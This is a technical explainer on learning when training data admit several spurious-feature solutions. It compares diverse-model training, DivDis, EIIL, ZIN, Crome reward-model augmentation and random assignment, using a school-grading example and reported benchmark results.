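A linear grader's gradient is its list of weights. The correctness, length and tone graders have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to one another. The weights (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) are also at right angles to one another. Each of these lists sums to 1 and fits the school's data perfectly, but none gives the intended grader. With a pass mark of one half, the grader with weights (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) fails a correct answer that is short and confident. A varied set of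 models therefore may not include the intended one.

In images, the penalty alone has a trivial solution, because models can differ by each relying on a different single pixel. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. To estimate which changes do occur, the method needs unlabelled images, ideally including the kinds expected in use.

This worked well on the collages of four pictures, where ordinary training had learned only the handwritten digit. Teney and colleagues trained eight models, fine-tuned them, and reported the best one for each test:

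| Informative picture at test time | Best of eight models | Model trained on the test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 67.4% | 68.6% |

These results assume a perfect choice among the eight, as do the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models recognise tumours at new hospitals. Accuracy at the test hospital rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 82.5% with the best new model, but the best model for one hospital was typically not the best for another.

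Training the models shows only that the data allow several solutions. Choosing one requires further information, though perhaps not much. The models' accuracy on a sample of 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on the full test set.

### Labelling the disagreements

Labels are most useful for examples on which the candidate models disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, build a method called DivDis around this idea. It needs labelled training data, unlabelled data from the new setting, and a few labels that a person supplies later:

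1. Train one network with several output heads, each of which has to predict the training labels correctly.
2. On the unlabelled data, push the heads' predictions towards statistical independence.
3. Rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree.
4. Ask a person to label the examples at the top of the ranking, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The method aims for independence rather than total disagreement so that the heads use different features. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another uses the same information.

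The most relevant test used the Waterbirds training set with every mismatched bird removed, so the background predicted the label perfectly. As with the school's original data, the labelled examples gave no reason to prefer the core factor. The unlabelled photographs contained all four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. An ordinary two-model ensemble reached 34.8%, and selecting its better member in the same way raised this only to 36.0%, because training had not produced a good model to select.

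DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% whether researchers tuned it using group labels or on average accuracy. Three other methods scored between 64.4% and 81.1% when tuned using group labels, but only between 24.4% and 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

To use DivDis, the school would need ungraded answers in which correctness, length and tone vary separately. If all eight combinations were equally common, the correctness and length graders would give independent grades, and the school could choose between them by labelling a correct, short answer. But the length and tone graders would also be independent, so the two heads could learn those instead, and the labels would then only help the school choose between two bad graders.

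Adding heads would help, and Lee and colleagues trained 20 on a toy problem. But more heads help only if the unlabelled data include examples where the factors differ. If the correct answers in the new collection were also always the neat ones, a correctness grader and a neatness grader would give every answer the same grade, and labelling answers couldn't show which grader was right. So although DivDis doesn't need a list of factors, it assumes that the new data separate them and that one of the heads has learned the right factor.

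### Environments inferred from the data

If a model's mistakes show what it relies on, we might also use them to create the environments that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposes a version of this idea called EIIL. EIIL first trains a reference model, usually in the ordinary way. It then divides the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the model's features and the label differs as much as possible from one group to the other. Finally, it treats the groups as environments and trains a new model with IRM or a related method.

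Suppose the reference model for ColoredMNIST classifies images by colour. The most revealing division puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and all other images in another. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second, a sharper contrast than the dataset's own environments provide.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Training with environment or group labels |
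| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. EIIL did not use the identity groups mentioned in the comments during training, but Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which still required knowing which groups to check.

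EIIL adds no data, so it can't exclude any predictor that the data allow. It chooses among them by assuming that the reference model has learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of wrong labels in ColoredMNIST. When more than 20% were wrong, the reference model relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM trained on the dataset's own environments. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the reference model learned the digit's shape. Ordinary training then worked well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to avoid.

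Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Consider a pooled set of coloured digits with these proportions:

| Which features match the label? | Share of images |
| --- | --- |
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

One explanation is that shape determines the label, with 25% noise, in both of two equally large environments, while colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Another is that colour determines the label, with 15% noise, in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both explanations give exactly the proportions in the table, but a predictor should use shape under the first and colour under the second. Knowing which environment each example came from would distinguish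 them, but pooling the data discards that information. The theorem shows that the same ambiguity arises for other distributions that mix environments.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and found that EIIL had a test accuracy of 67.2% when shape was the core feature and 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which had the environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. Despite the theorem, EIIL can be useful when a developer has good reason to think that the spurious feature is the easy one, as is plausible for length in essays. But it would fail on the school's original data, because length matches the grade in every answer and therefore in every group EIIL could form.

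### Using the date or place of each example

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an extra variable recorded with each example, such as its date or location. It looks for a division based on that variable that makes unstable features as visible as possible, while another part of the training tries to find features that remain stable. Within the setting they analyse, the extra variable has to meet two conditions:

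- Once the core features are known, no division based on the variable gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some such division changes how well the feature predicts the label.

Dividing the examples by the label itself would break the first condition. If one environment contained every answer that passed and the other every answer that failed, even correctness would seem unstable, because a correct answer would always pass in the first and always fail in the second. EIIL has no general guarantee because it divides the examples freely, one by one, which allows this split.

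On CelebA, Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiles when gender was a misleading clue. They gave ZIN descriptions such as whether a person looked young or wore glasses, but not the gender labels. With one description, accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four descriptions and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

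A second experiment trained models to classify land cover using satellite data from other continents, then tested them on Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Climate carries information about land cover itself, which violates the first condition.

The extra variable adds information, so it can rule out predictors that pooled data can't. A designer doesn't have to name the spurious features, but does have to assume that each one's correlation with the label varies with the recorded variable. If neat handwriting went with correct answers equally often every year, dividing the answers by year would not show that handwriting is spurious.

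### Naming the core factors instead

A designer may find it easier to say what makes an answer good than to list everything that doesn't matter. Srivastava and colleagues rely on this in Crome, the reward-model method that combines edits to core factors with tied pairs. A language model proposes a causal rubric, a list of the qualities that should determine an answer's score. Neither the designer nor the model needs to list spurious factors.

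Crome raised scores on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A reward model that compares answers in pairs, built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type, but it did worse on a set of difficult chat questions in three of the six.

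reWordBench, which rewrites RewardBench's material without changing its meaning, is a more direct test of spurious reliance. With the same base model, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite. But the rewrites reduced accuracy by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, which is a small difference. Most of Crome's lead on the rewritten material therefore seems to come from its higher accuracy on the originals.

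Srivastava and colleagues write that intervening on the rubric alone is mostly enough to reduce sensitivity to a much larger set of spurious features. Their own comparison is a reason to be cautious about this claim, since training with core edits but no ties did worse than every version with ties.

The way reward models learn from preferences may explain this. Suppose the score is w₁c + w₂l + w₃t, where c, l and t are correctness, length and tone. If an edit changes only correctness, length and tone cancel and the two scores differ by w₁, so training on that preference doesn't directly affect w₂ or w₃. By contrast, a pass-or-fail classifier trained on pairs in which the edit flips the label learns to ignore the factors that stay fixed. Core edits can still reduce a reward model's reliance on length indirectly, by raising w₁ until correctness explains the original preferences.

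The ties directly train the reward model to ignore spurious factors. Both answers in a tied pair accompany an unrelated question, so the model has to ignore whatever differs between them, including factors that nobody has named. But the method assumes that a model that ignores length in irrelevant answers will also ignore it in relevant ones. Let r be 1 for an answer that addresses the question and 0 for one that doesn't. A reward model that scores answers as r × (c + l) gives zero to both answers in every such tie, yet still rewards length whenever an answer is on topic.

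The formal guarantee assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a core factor never changes a spurious one. Under these and other conditions, the error depends only logarithmically on the number of spurious factors. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits to a core factor can also change a spurious one.

An incomplete rubric is another risk. In Joshi and He's linear model of incomplete edits, a classifier learns to ignore core factors that the editors leave unchanged. Preference pairs are safer, because a core factor that is the same in both answers cancels out, just as length does. Ties may be more dangerous, because two answers to the wrong question can still differ in clarity or politeness, and a tie teaches the reward model to ignore those qualities even if they should count. The higher average scores suggest that any such damage was limited, but they don't show whether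 Crome has stopped relying on a particular feature.

Crome excludes some predictors, since each preference and each tie adds a constraint. It doesn't need a list of spurious factors, but it still depends on a good list of core factors and a language model that can change them one at a time.

### Assigning a factor at random

Random assignment gives more limited protection against unlisted factors. Suppose a designer tosses a coin for each answer and lengthens the answer if the coin lands heads. Because the toss is unrelated to the answer's correctness, neatness or any other property, the lengthened answers were, on average, the same as the others before editing. The difference between the two groups' average scores therefore estimates the effect of the edit.

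This balance holds only on average. If half of 100 answers are neat and the coin splits them into two groups of 50, the share of neat answers will typically differ between the groups by about 10 percentage points. With 20 such unlisted factors, one will probably differ by about 20 points. A larger sample reduces these differences.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias from a bundled edit, which changes more than one feature at once. Imagine a grader that ignores length but adds 5 points for each unit of detail, and editors who add 0.6 units of detail whenever they lengthen an answer by one unit. The measured effect of length will be close to 3 points, although the true effect is zero. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, increasing the sample from 400 answers to 40,000 reduces the standard error from 1 point to 0.1, but the estimate will still be close to 3.

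Random assignment often adds little when measuring a finished model, because an analyst can have the model score both versions of the same answer separately. It is more useful with human markers, who may remember the first version, and it can also help create training data. Randomly lengthening or shortening the school's answers while keeping their grades would make length useless for predicting the grade, but would leave tone and neatness as predictive as before.

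Randomising correctness would have a much wider effect. Suppose editors toss a coin to decide whether to make each answer correct or incorrect, change nothing else, and grade the result. Length, tone and neatness then have no relation to the grade, even if nobody thought to list them. A grader that used only one of them would be right about half the time. The edited answers would fill four of the eight combinations of correctness, length and tone. The 16 rules that still fit would not include the length-only, tone-only or majority-vote graders.

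But like other incomplete edits, these would also remove the relation between the grade and any core factor that the editors don't change. The coin toss also doesn't separate factors that are bundled together. If a language model uses the same phrase whenever it inserts an error, that phrase still predicts a fail perfectly.
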